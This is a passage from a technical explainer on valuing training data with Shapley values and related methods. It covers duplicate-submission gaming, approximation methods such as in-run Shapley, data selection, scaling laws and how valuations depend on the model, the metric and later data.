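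For the three students, the solution is 5 points each for Ana and Ben and 4 for Chen, with a shortfall of 5. Ana's notes alone are worth 10 points, so the 5 she receives leaves her exactly 5 short. Chen gets less because Chen's notes alone are worth only 8, so Chen has less to gain by leaving.

Yan and Procaccia cite behavioural studies in which the core predicted better than the Shapley value how people divide money in markets. But the idea of stability fits data poorly when contributions overlap. The three students could earn 10, 10 and 8 points alone, a total of 28, but the company has only 14 to share. If another company would pay Ana for 10 points, an offer of 5 won't keep her. The core exists when contributions reinforce each other strongly enough, but Yan and Procaccia acknowledge that training data usually has diminishing returns.

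The experimental evidence is also mixed. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and found that the least core was better than the Shapley value at identifying the most useful examples, but otherwise performed about as well or worse. They could not confirm that clean data gets a larger share of the total as the rest of the data becomes noisier.

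| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.33 | 14 |
| Banzhaf | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1) | 7.47 | 7.47 | 6.67 | 21.6 |
| Least core | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

### Entering the same data twice

Suppose Ben never took part. With only Ana and Chen, the Shapley values are 8 and 6. If Ana now submits her notes a second time under a false name, the company's table of gains is the same as it was with Ben. Her two names get 4.33 points each, or 8.67 together, and Chen's value falls to 5.33. Ana has gained 0.67 points at Chen's expense without improving the model.

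The gain comes from the 4 points of material that Ana and Chen share. Ana gets half of those points under one name and two thirds under two names. A third name would bring her total to 9. As she adds more names, her total approaches 10 and Chen's falls towards 4, Chen's leave-one-out value, because Chen almost always arrives after at least one of the copies.

Copying increases the copier's share here because the two students' notes are substitutes, which are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Copying reduces that share when the files are complements, which are worth more together. Suppose the exam questions and answers from the earlier example are worth 12 points together, and each student gets 6. If the student with the questions submits them twice, the student with the answers arrives after at least one copy in two thirds of the orders and so gets 8 points, leaving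 4 for the copier. The student with the questions would do better to split them into two files that are useless without each other. All three files are then essential and get 4 points each, giving that student 8.

Other rules differ widely in how much they reward copying. In the case with only Ana and Chen, her share of the total value is:

| Rule | One name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|
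| Leave-one-out | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| Banzhaf | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1) | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Least core | 57% | 71% | 71% |

Under the Banzhaf value, Ana's share rises when she adds a second name. Her own points, which are 8, 8 and 6, never increase, but the second name lowers Chen's value from 6 to 5. Beta Shapley with these settings is much easier to exploit, because it puts most of the weight on datasets that contain none of the other copies.

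This is hard to prevent without hurting honest contributors. The company's table is the same whether the second set of notes comes from Ben or from Ana under a false name, so a rule that uses only the table must assign the same values in both cases. To remove Ana's incentive, the rule would have to give the two sets at most 8 points in total, even when Ben is a real person who wrote his own notes.

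One option is to merge identical contributions, value them as one and split the result. Ana and Ben would then get 4 each and Chen 6, which still adds up to 14. This protects Chen, but Ana could still take points from Ben by entering twice, which would give her two of the three shares of the 8 points.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) instead proposes reducing a contribution's Shapley value the more it resembles the others. Suppose the company halves a contribution's value for every identical copy in the dataset. Ana's two names would then get 2.17 points each, or 4.33 together, less than the 8 she would get with one. But the values no longer add up to the full gain, and the reduction makes sabotage easier. If Ben copies Ana's notes, her value falls from 8 to 2.17, rather than to 4.33 as it would under the ordinary Shapley value. The rule also needs a good measure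 of similarity, since Ana could reword her notes before submitting them again.

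## Computing Shapley values and using them to choose data

For three students, the company could try every combination of notes in eight training runs. Each additional contributor doubles the number of runs. With 50 contributors there are about 10¹⁵ possible datasets, and at one second per training run the calculation would take 36 million years. Anyone who wants Shapley values for real data has to estimate them, use a model simple enough for a shortcut that gives exact values, or calculate something slightly different.

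### Sampling random orders

Ghorbani and Zou average a contribution's credit over a random sample of arrival orders instead of all of them, which gives an unbiased estimate. Each arrival takes one training run, so with 50 contributors, 1,000 orders take 50,000 runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Ana's credit ranges from 0 to 10 points depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A hundred random orders would estimate her value of 4.33 with a standard error of about 0.45, and 10,000 orders would reduce that to about 0.045.

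Contributions that arrive late usually add little. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop partway through an order once the gains become negligible, and credit the remaining contributions with zero. This rule can stop too early. If the order is Ana, Ben, Chen, then Ben adds nothing, and a company that stopped there would miss Chen's 4 points. It is safer to stop when the score is close to the score for the full dataset.

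### An exact answer for nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by finding the most similar training example and copying its label. Wang and colleagues point out that one can calculate exact Shapley values for this kind of classifier without measuring the utility of any dataset.

For one test case, the utility is 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong or has no data. The training examples run from 1, the nearest to the test case, to n, the furthest. Let rᵢ be 1 if example i has the same label as the test case and 0 otherwise.

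The furthest example affects the answer only if it arrives first, which happens in one order out of n. Its value is therefore

φₙ = rₙ / n

Now compare example i with the next one out, i + 1. Swapping one for the other changes the answer only if the dataset contains none of the i − 1 examples that are nearer than both. In a random order, the chance of arriving before all i − 1 of those is 1/i, so

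φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁) / i

Suppose there are four training examples and their labels, from nearest to furthest, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Working inwards from the furthest gives

- φ₄ = 0
- φ₃ = 0 + (1 − 0)/3 = 1/3
- φ₂ = 1/3 + (0 − 1)/2 = −1/6
- φ₁ = −1/6 + (1 − 0)/1 = 5/6

The values add up to 1, the utility of the full dataset. Example 2 has a leave-one-out value of zero because example 1 is nearer and determines the answer whether or not example 2 is there. Its Shapley value is negative because it would lead to the wrong answer in some datasets without example 1.

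If the K nearest examples vote and the score is the share of the K votes that are right, the last term is multiplied by min(K, i)/K. The company averages the values over the test cases to value data for a whole test set. Most of the computation is sorting examples by distance, so the method is fast enough for very large datasets. Some researchers use it as a stand-in for a neural network, but Wang and colleagues warn that nobody knows how closely the resulting values match those for the network.

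### Counting only the relevant data

Many other models rely on a small part of the training data for any one prediction. A decision tree uses the examples that fall in the same branch as the test case. A graph neural network, which makes predictions about items in a network of links, mainly uses items within a few links of the test case. *Local Shapley*, by Yang and colleagues, turns this into a general method. For each test case, it picks out a "support set" of relevant training examples and gives all the others a value of zero. A support set of ten examples has only 1,024 subsets, however large the full dataset is. Similar test cases have overlapping support sets, so the algorithm trains on each distinct subset once and reuses the result. When support sets are too large for this, it samples from their subsets.

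Suppose each ignored example could change z's marginal contribution by at most a certain amount. Yang and colleagues prove that the error in z's value is then at most half the sum of those amounts, because an ignored example comes before z in only half of all orders.

For a nearest-neighbour classifier of handwritten digits, ordinary sampling took 1.1 billion model evaluations to converge, compared with 65 million for sampling with early stopping and 0.9 million for the local method. For a graph neural network, the local method reduced the number from 28 million to 1.7 million, which is still far too many for a large language model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for models in which every parameter depends on all the data.

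They varied the size of the support set for the digits and used the values to choose a tenth of the training data:

| Size of support set | Correlation with ordinary Shapley estimates | Accuracy when trained on the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 68.3% |
| 3 | 0.619 | 71.7% |
| 10 | 0.839 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 0.901 | 70.5% |
| All data (ordinary sampling) | | 60.0% |

Larger support sets gave values closer to the ordinary Shapley estimates, but increasing their size beyond three examples didn't improve the choice of data. The ordinary estimates led to the worst choice. Noise may explain part of this, but the result is a first sign that a better estimate of the Shapley value isn't necessarily a better guide to which data to keep.

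### Learning to predict the values

A company that wants to pay contributors for each answer its model gives would need new Shapley values for every answer. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict these values directly.

Sun and colleagues use the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a fitting problem. Suppose we want one number per student such that the numbers add up to 14 and the sum for each group is as close as possible to that group's real gain. The best fit by squared error is 4.33, 4.33 and 5.33, which are the Shapley values. With more than three contributors, the fit gives more weight to very small and very large datasets. The network can therefore learn without being trained on true Shapley values. At each step, they train a small model on a random subset of the data and measure its confidence in a particular answer. They then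 adjust the network so that the sum of its predicted values for that subset is closer to this confidence.

They tested the method on models trained on only 100 images. For each test image of a digit, they removed the 10% of training images with the highest values and retrained the model. The loss on the test image was 4.01 with the network's values and 0.50 with values from sampling random orders. The network seemed much better at finding the images that mattered, but the comparison was uneven because its values were specific to the test image, while the sampled values were for the whole test set. Training the network took 2,353 seconds, compared with 15,731 for sampling. The network has a fixed set of outputs for the 100 training images, so the company would have to train it again whenever someone contributed new data.

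### Dividing up a single training run

All these methods involve training on many subsets or using a very simple model. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues designed for large models, needs only one ordinary training run. It divides the fall in validation loss at each training step among the examples in that step's batch, then adds up each example's shares over the run.

Within a step, the players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset is the fall in loss that the step would have produced if it had used only that subset's gradients, starting from the parameters the model really had at that point. Each step changes the model only slightly, so a simple formula gives a good approximation to z's share:

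η g_v · g_z − (η²/2) g_z · H_v G

Here η is the learning rate, g_v is the gradient of the validation loss, g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, H_v is the Hessian of the validation loss, and G is the sum of the batch's gradients. The first term is the direct effect of z and equals TracIn's ideal score. The second accounts for overlap with the rest of the batch. In tests on GPT-2, the first term alone predicted a step's change in loss to within about 10%, and both terms together to within 4%.

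For example, take a model with one parameter, θ, currently 0, and a validation loss of (θ − 3)², which is therefore 9. A page of Ana's notes and Ben's identical page would each increase θ by 1. If both pages are in the same batch, θ rises to 2 and the loss falls by 8. Either page alone would reduce the loss by 5, and adding the other would reduce it by 3 more, so the Shapley value of each page is the average of 5 and 3, which is 4. The first term of the formula gives each page 6, or 12 in total, which is more than the entire loss. The second term subtracts 2 from each, which gives the correct value of 4.

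Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training much slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of a network's layers. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the product of two short lists of numbers, its inputs to the layer and its errors at the output. The dot product of two gradients therefore equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the errors, and ordinary training already computes both lists. With this shortcut, the first-order version ran almost as fast as normal training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

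#### How the in-run value differs

The in-run value does not estimate the retraining-based Shapley value, because the in-run method averages over orders within a batch but takes the batches in the order they were used. Suppose Ana's and Ben's pages fall in different batches. The first page moves θ from 0 to 1 and earns 5, and the second moves it from 1 to 2 and earns 3, so which student earns more depends on how the computer shuffled the data. With retraining, each page would be worth 4.

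It also counts only immediate effects. A page that explains notation might reduce the loss very little when the model trains on it but make later pages much more useful, and those later pages would get the credit. Wang and colleagues describe the summed utility as the change in loss if the run had used only a subset of the data, but the actual change would differ because every step in the sum starts from parameters that the full dataset produced.

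With this starting point, the in-run method also avoids scoring models trained on tiny datasets. It values data for the model the company will actually use, and the values add up to the total fall in loss over the run. But the company must choose its validation examples before training, or save copies of the model during training and accept an approximation.

#### Results

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text that its curators had already filtered. About 16% of the passages had negative second-order values. A model retrained without those passages reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Computing the values took a full training run, so removing the passages saves computation only if a company will train on the data again.

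The formula assumes plain gradient descent, although most developers use Adam or a variant such as AdamW. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values for the same data by retraining with each optimizer and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets of values. Some of this disagreement may come from the noise between runs that Wang and Jia found in Shapley estimates. A more direct test compared the original formula and a version that accounts for Adam with the measured effects of individual examples on single Adam steps. The correlation was 0.84 for the original formula and above 0.99 for the Adam version.

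Ding and colleagues then used the new version to remove the lowest-valued tenth of 5,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing a random tenth. When they removed 30%, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points, or about seven of the 872 test sentences.

### What happens with many contributors

As more people contribute data, each one's share of the total gain should fall. Tamine and colleagues worked out how fast. They keep one contributor's dataset fixed and add others drawn at random from the same population. With I contributors in total, the fixed dataset's Shapley value is approximately

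(its size / average size) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

where c measures how much the dataset shifts the overall mixture of data in a direction that improves the score. The last factor shrinks at about the rate of log I / I. Going from 100 contributors to 1,000 reduces the value to about a seventh of what it was. By the same approximation, the leave-one-out value would fall to a tenth. The Shapley value falls more slowly because it also counts small datasets.

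If a dataset has the same mixture as everyone else's, c is zero and its value shrinks faster, however large the dataset is. This result follows partly from Tamine and colleagues' assumption that utility depends only on the mixture of the data, not the amount. In practice, more of the same data often helps, and their formula leaves that benefit out.

The result also shows how hard it is to estimate values when there are many contributors. An error of 0.01 is tolerable if the value is 0.1 but useless if the value is 0.007. For I contributors, the number of sampled marginal contributions needed to guarantee a small relative error grows faster than I²/(log I)². Going from 100 contributors to 1,000 takes at least 44 times as many samples for each contributor. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in simulations with up to 3,500 contributors the error fell faster than the guarantee implies.

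### Choosing the data with the highest values

People often use Shapley values to choose data, keeping only the data with the highest values. This can select the wrong data even when the values are exact. Chen has the highest Shapley value of the three students, but if the company can afford only one set of notes, it should buy Ana's or Ben's. Either set is worth 10 points alone, while Chen's is worth 8.

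The mistake can be worse when the company buys more than one set. Suppose the material shared only by Ana and Ben is worth 12 points instead of 6. Their Shapley values rise to 7.33 each, while Chen's stays at 5.33. If the company buys the two sets with the highest values, it gets Ana's and Ben's identical notes and gains 16 points. It would have gained 20 points from either other pair, so picking two sets at random would have gained 18.7 points on average.

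In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Any rule that uses only Shapley values to decide which of two datasets is better has one worst-case chance of being right when the first dataset is at least as good, and another when the second is better. These two chances can't add up to more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves, because very different utility functions can have the same Shapley values. With 50 contributors, the calculation reduces about 10¹⁵ utilities to 50 numbers, and the buyer may need the information that is lost. The proof also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

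The theorem covers every utility function, including ones that no real model would produce. It shows that choosing data by Shapley value isn't guaranteed to give a good selection without further assumptions, but it doesn't show that the selection is usually bad.

#### When the highest values are the best choice

Wang and colleagues also identify a class of utility functions for which choosing the highest values is always optimal. They call these monotonically transformed modular functions. Each contribution has a fixed strength, w, and the utility of a dataset depends only on the total strength:

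U(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of w over the contributions in S)

where w₀ is a constant and f never decreases as the total rises.

Suppose three files have strengths of 8, 5 and 3, and a model's gain equals the total strength of the files it is trained on, up to a maximum of 10 points. The three files together gain 10 points instead of 16, so there is plenty of redundancy. Their Shapley values are 5.33, 2.83 and 1.83, in the same order as their strengths. Replacing a weaker file with a stronger one never lowers the total strength, so it never lowers the gain, whatever else is in the dataset. Choosing the one or two files with the highest Shapley values therefore always gives the largest possible gain for that number of files.

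The students' notes don't fit this pattern. Ben's notes are better than Chen's when the company has nothing else but worse when it already has Ana's, and fixed strengths could not produce that reversal.

Mislabeled data often comes close to the ideal case, because a correct example is usually at least as good as a mislabeled one in any dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression. On clean datasets, choosing by Shapley value did slightly better or worse than choosing at random, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random selections. When they flipped many of the labels, choosing by Shapley value matched or beat the best random selection. Shapley values can separate good data from bad but are often little help in choosing among good data, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about how useful they are.

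#### Valuing data for each test question

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, respond that the problem comes from using a single score for the whole validation set, because averaging over all the questions hides which ones each contribution helps with. If each training example either always helps with a given validation question or always hurts, whenever it has any effect, then a selection's total Shapley value for that question is a good guide to whether the model will answer it correctly. Tian and colleagues found few violations of this assumption in their tests.

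Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for every pair of training example and validation question. This takes no extra training, because each trained model has to answer all the questions anyway. NASH then looks for the selection with the highest value of

the sum over all questions of −exp(−λ × the selection's total value for that question)

where λ is a positive constant. The exponential gives diminishing returns, so adding value on a question the selection already covers well counts for less than adding it on a neglected one. Without it, the method would just pick the highest overall values again. NASH builds the selection greedily, adding whichever example raises the sum most.

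In the case where the highest values led the company to buy identical notes, suppose each percentage point is one question. Ana and Ben each have a value of 0.5 on the 12 questions that only their notes cover, and Chen has a value of 1 on the four that only Chen's notes cover. The questions that all three students cover don't affect the choice. With λ = 2, NASH chooses Ana's notes first. Adding Ben's would then raise the sum by 2.8, while adding Chen's would raise it by 3.5, so NASH picks Chen and gains the full 20 points. With λ = 1, the returns diminish too slowly, so NASH still picks Ben. Tian and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to λ.

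They tested NASH on logistic regression and on fine-tuned language models, including Llama-2-7B. It beat ordinary Shapley selection and random selection at every size they tried, and it kept its lead when they added wrong labels. Once they had the Shapley values, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took less than a minute. They judged the selections by validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to raise, so its lead may be smaller on new questions.

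NASH improves on ordinary Shapley selection because it doesn't rank the items. A ranking gives each item one fixed place, but the best item to add next depends on what has already been selected. Sometimes no ranking gives the best selection at every size, however the company calculates it. Suppose Ana's notes are worth 10 points, while a file of exam questions and a file of answers are worth 12 together but nothing apart, and Ana's notes add nothing to the two files. The best single purchase is Ana's notes, but the best pair is the two files. A ranking has to put Ana's notes first to get the single purchase right, and then its top two items can't be the two files.

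## How the value of one example depends on the rest

An example is worth less if the dataset already contains something similar. Its value can also change when the dataset grows, or when the developer trains a different model or scores the model differently. In systems that collect data as they learn, an example can also affect which data they collect next.

### The size of the dataset

Covert and colleagues asked how fast an example's value shrinks as the dataset grows, and whether it shrinks equally fast for every example. Let ψₖ(z) be the average marginal contribution of example z to random datasets of k other examples, measured as a fall in the model's loss. Their proposed law is

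ψₖ(z) ≈ c(z) / k^α(z)

where c sets the overall size of the contribution and α sets how quickly it declines. Both can differ from one example to the next.

Covert and colleagues tested the law on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB, using logistic regression to classify them as positive or negative. For each review, they chose ten dataset sizes between 100 and 1,000, drew 1,000 random datasets of each size, and averaged the review's effect at each size. The law predicts that each review's averages will form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The fitted lines explained more than 98% of the variation in these averages. The researchers then repeated the test with small neural networks and support vector machines, and with photographs and particle-physics data. The law explained about 93% or more of the variation for every combination of model and data.

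The most common exponents were between 1 and 1.5, so doubling the dataset typically divides an example's value by between 2 and 2.8. Ordinary scaling laws, which predict a model's error from the amount of data alone, suggest similar exponents. If the error falls as b/k^λ, where k is the size of the dataset, one more typical example reduces it by about bλ/k^(λ+1), so the exponent for an example should be one more than the exponent for the whole dataset.

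Because the exponents differ, the more valuable of two examples can become the less valuable as the dataset grows. Suppose one example has c = 1 and α = 1, and another has c = 10 and α = 1.5. Their values are equal in a dataset of 100. The second is worth twice as much as the first in a dataset of 25, and half as much in a dataset of 400. For logistic regression, Covert and colleagues found that the values of examples far from the boundary between the two classes tended to fall fastest. They suggest that almost any example helps to place the boundary at first, but only examples close to it help to refine it later.

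They also used the law to choose 20 examples from a pool of 1,000, either for a dataset of 100 or for a dataset of 1,000. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the chosen examples to datasets of each size.

| How the 20 examples were chosen | Reviews, added to 100 | Reviews, added to 1,000 | Photographs, added to 100 | Photographs, added to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
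| Best for a dataset of 100 | 2.22 | 0.06 | 3.28 | 0.05 |
| Best for a dataset of 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.99 | 0.17 |
| At random | 1.00 | 0.03 | 2.01 | 0.04 |

The examples chosen for the wrong dataset size did little or no better than random ones. A company that estimates the value of data in a small pilot and then buys for a large dataset could therefore lose most of the benefit of choosing its examples.

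Covert and colleagues left large deep-learning models to later work, and scaling laws for language models usually treat data in bulk. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), for example, describes a law in which each further pass over the same text contributes exponentially less. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) shows that laws of this kind imply diminishing returns, but criticises them for valuing data only by size. Under such a law, a page of advertising is worth as much as an equally long page of a textbook.

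### The other examples

The individual scaling law is also limited because it averages over random datasets. A company has one particular dataset, and an example's value to it depends on whether that dataset already contains something similar. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, study a simple model of this, in which the data falls into groups of interchangeable examples and the trained model needs one example from each group. An example is then worth the full loss from missing its group if the dataset contains no other example from that group, and nothing otherwise.

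Suppose each group has five members, and leaving out all five lowers accuracy by 5 points. Every example then has a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of 1. An example's marginal contribution is 5 points if no other member of its group is in the dataset, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value correctly averages these contributions, but it doesn't equal the example's contribution to any particular dataset.

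#### Why individual effects don't add up

Adding up the values of separate items is unreliable. Suppose a model is the mean of 2, 4, 6, 20 and 20, which is 10.4, and its score is its squared error on the number 6. Removing one 20 lowers the mean by 2.4, to 8. Removing both lowers it by 6.4, to 4, which is more than twice as far because fewer numbers remain in the average. But the error falls from 19.36 to 4 in both cases, because 8 and 4 are equally far from 6. Adding the reductions from removing each 20 separately would give 30.72, twice the actual reduction from removing both.

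Removing both numbers moves the model 2.7 times as far as removing one, but improves the score no more. Adding up the individual effects would predict exactly twice the effect on both measures. The sum can therefore be too small or too large for the same pair of examples, depending on what the developer measures.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work out the first of these effects for linear regression. Removing c identical copies of an example changes a prediction by

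c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one copy. Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value for that example depends on its own label. For the mean of five numbers, h is 0.2, and two copies give 2 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 2.7. As ch approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit, so examples that look unimportant one at a time can have an enormous effect together.

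Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and they also describe its opposite, cancellation. Removing either of two examples alone may raise a prediction, but once one is gone, removing the other pushes the prediction back down. Both problems remain even if the individual effects are exact. As with the students' notes, it helps to remove one example at a time and recalculate the scores before choosing the next, although this takes more computation.

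Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction to the influence estimate instead. If Δ is the sum of the parameter shifts estimated for the removed examples, g_q is the gradient of the query's loss and H_q is its Hessian, then

change in query loss ≈ g_q · Δ + ½ Δ · H_q Δ

The first term is the usual sum of influences. For the two 20s, it predicts that the error on 6 will fall by 33.8, which is more than the whole error. The second term reduces the predicted fall by 14.7, to 19.0, which is much closer to the true fall of 15.4.

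The second term can be split into one part for each pair of examples. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the sign of a pair's part depends on the labels. Two similar examples are substitutes if they have the same label and complements if they have different labels, because a pair with different labels shows the model where to draw the boundary. For example, a positive and a negative film review that differ in only one phrase can teach a classifier what that phrase means.

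In all six combinations of dataset and model tested, the corrected estimate came closer than ordinary influence to the actual results of removing groups of examples and retraining. When used to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the other influence-based and similarity-based methods on five of seven tasks. Selection by ordinary influence did worse than random choice there, probably because its top examples were so alike.

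#### Value that rises before it falls

Most of these cases involve substitutes, but an example can also become more valuable as the dataset grows, if the added data complements it. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), give a case with a very simple model, which must learn to classify numbers between 0 and 1 as below or above 0.5. It places its threshold halfway between the nearest examples from the two classes. If its training data contains only one class, it always predicts that class.

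Consider the value of the example 0.6, with a coin toss as the starting point:

- Alone, it adds nothing, because the model predicts "above" every time and is right half the time.
- If the model already has 0.4, it adds 50 points. The threshold moves to exactly 0.5 and accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.
- If the model already has 0.4 and 0.7, it adds only 5 points, because the threshold was already at 0.55.

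Patel and colleagues proved that such jumps become small for this model once it has a large random sample. They then looked for jumps in two more realistic tasks, including telling handwritten 3s from 5s. Adding other examples sometimes increased an example's value, but the largest increases they found shrank as the dataset grew. This supports the usual assumption of diminishing returns for large datasets, but less so for rare subjects. A corpus of a trillion words may contain only two pages about a particular disease, so for questions about that disease the model is still learning from a very small dataset.

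### The model

Valuing data on a large language model takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a small one and assume that the results carry over. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption by training language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that led to low loss in small models also did so in large ones.

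The losses of models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, correlated strongly with those of the large models. This was true even on tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses, because the loss still falls when the probability of the right answer rises slightly. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest.

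Whole datasets differ much more than single documents do, so a small model can rank datasets well and documents badly. Khaddaj and colleagues studied individual training examples in image classifiers, using influence scores computed on small networks to predict the behaviour of a large one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network was 1,000 times smaller, but 0.21 is already a poor score. The experiment shows that small networks can replace large ones in this method with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show whether accurate values would transfer equally well.

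There is reason to doubt that the values of examples would carry over between language models of different sizes, because the most influential passages in Grosse and colleagues' experiments changed with the size of the model. The type of model also matters. When Covert and colleagues compared the exponents of the same examples under different types of model, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.50 for film reviews and close to zero for two of the three comparisons on physics data.

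The settings used to train a small model can change which dataset looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on a public web dataset and on a version with more of the near-duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results than the stricter version at one learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

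Which of two datasets is more useful can depend on the learning rate, even over a single training step. For a learning rate η, the change in validation loss is roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well the data's gradient matches the validation gradient and b depends on the curvature. Suppose a and b are 4 and 6 for one dataset and 3 and 2 for another. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.34 compared with 0.28. At a learning rate of 0.5, the second lowers it more, by 1.0 compared with 0.5.

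Since developers tune these settings for the dataset they finally use, Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset's value should be its performance under its own best settings. They estimate this with little compute by training the small model with a tiny learning rate, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model. The method ranks whole datasets. It would be less useful for studying how single examples interact, because those interactions are in the second term, which a tiny learning rate keeps small.

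### The score

Even with the data and the model fixed, the values depend on how the company scores the model. Suppose the three students' company cares only whether its model passes an exam. If passing takes a gain of 10 points, either Ana's or Ben's notes are enough alone, and Chen's notes never affect whether the model passes. Ana and Ben then have Shapley values of one half each, and Chen has zero. If passing takes 14 points, the model can't pass without Chen's notes. Chen's value is then two thirds, and Ana and Ben get one sixth each.

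Two reasonable scores for the same task can also give the same example very different values. Accuracy counts all errors equally. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags, so it suits tasks where positives are rare. Suppose ten of 100 borrowers will default, and a model flags two of them and nobody else. Adding one training example makes it flag four more defaulters and five borrowers who will repay. Accuracy falls from 92% to 91%, which gives the example a negative value, but the F1 score rises from 0.33 to 0.57, which gives it a large positive one.

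Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ranked the examples in eight datasets by their value under each of these scores. They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the two scores put every pair of examples in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. These are four of the eight:

| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
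|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

With the Shapley value on the credit data, the two scores ordered nearly three quarters of all pairs differently. The Banzhaf value was steadier on every dataset except Pol. Tamine and colleagues conclude that data valuation isn't a reliable guide for a dataset when equally valid scores produce such different rankings.

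If the disagreement comes from a trade-off, a developer can calculate it in advance. Suppose a company scores a chatbot on both helpfulness and harmlessness. One contribution is worth 8 points for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another is worth 4 and 5. Semivalues are linear, so if helpfulness has weight ν and harmlessness has weight 1 − ν, the contributions are worth 2 + 6ν and 5 − ν. The first is worth more when ν is above about 0.43. Tamine and colleagues plot every example as a point with two such coordinates and measure how far the weights can change before the ranking does. The same calculation works for a change of test set if the score is an average over questions, because a new mix of questions only changes the weights.

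Diehl and Wilson show that someone who wants to favour particular contributors can search efficiently through defensible scores, for instance by varying the relative weight of false alarms and missed cases, and pick the one that suits them. An honest analyst can use the same search to report the highest and lowest value each person could receive. If that range is wide, reporting only one value hides how much it depends on the choice of score.

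### The data that comes later

Everything so far assumes that removing an example leaves the others unchanged. That assumption fails for a system that uses what it has learned to decide what data to collect next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* separates two questions about an early example in such a system. The first is how the final model would differ if the system had not learned from the example but had then received exactly the same later data. The paper calls this replay. The second is how the final model would differ if the system had not learned from the example and had then collected its own later data.

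The same rating can have negative value if later data is held fixed and positive value if the rating affects what the system collects next. Suppose an early rating from a user is slightly misleading and lowers the model's accuracy by 1 point, but it leads the system to ask about a topic on which it has little data, and the answers raise accuracy by 5 points. Without the rating, the system would have asked about something else and gained 2 points. With the later data held fixed, removing the rating improves the model by 1 point, so the rating is worth −1. If removing the rating also changes the later data, the model gains 4 points with the rating and 2 without it, so the rating is worth +2. The difference of 3 points is the rating's effect on what the system collected.

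The value of a rating in such a system depends on when it is given, because an identical rating a month later would reach a different model and lead to different questions. This value is also much harder to measure. The paper proves that replay cannot in general reveal the full effect, even if the developer knows how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data, because the developer still doesn't know how likely each sequence would have been after the change.

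Developers can estimate what data the altered system would have collected in one case, when the system affects later data only through choices whose probabilities they know. If the original system had a 50% chance of asking about a topic and the altered one would have had a 20% chance, developers give the records of those questions a weight of 0.4. This method requires that the original system had some chance of making every choice the altered one might have made. It also fails if the system affects users in unknown ways, for example if bad answers drive some of them away.

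### Whether data has an intrinsic value

Buying training data would be easier if each example had an intrinsic value, meaning that it made the same difference whatever else the model learned from. Bai and Zhi find that this happens in a class of simple models when the examples' features have nothing in common. Real documents share words, facts and grammar, so a language model's training data seems unlikely to come close to meeting that condition.

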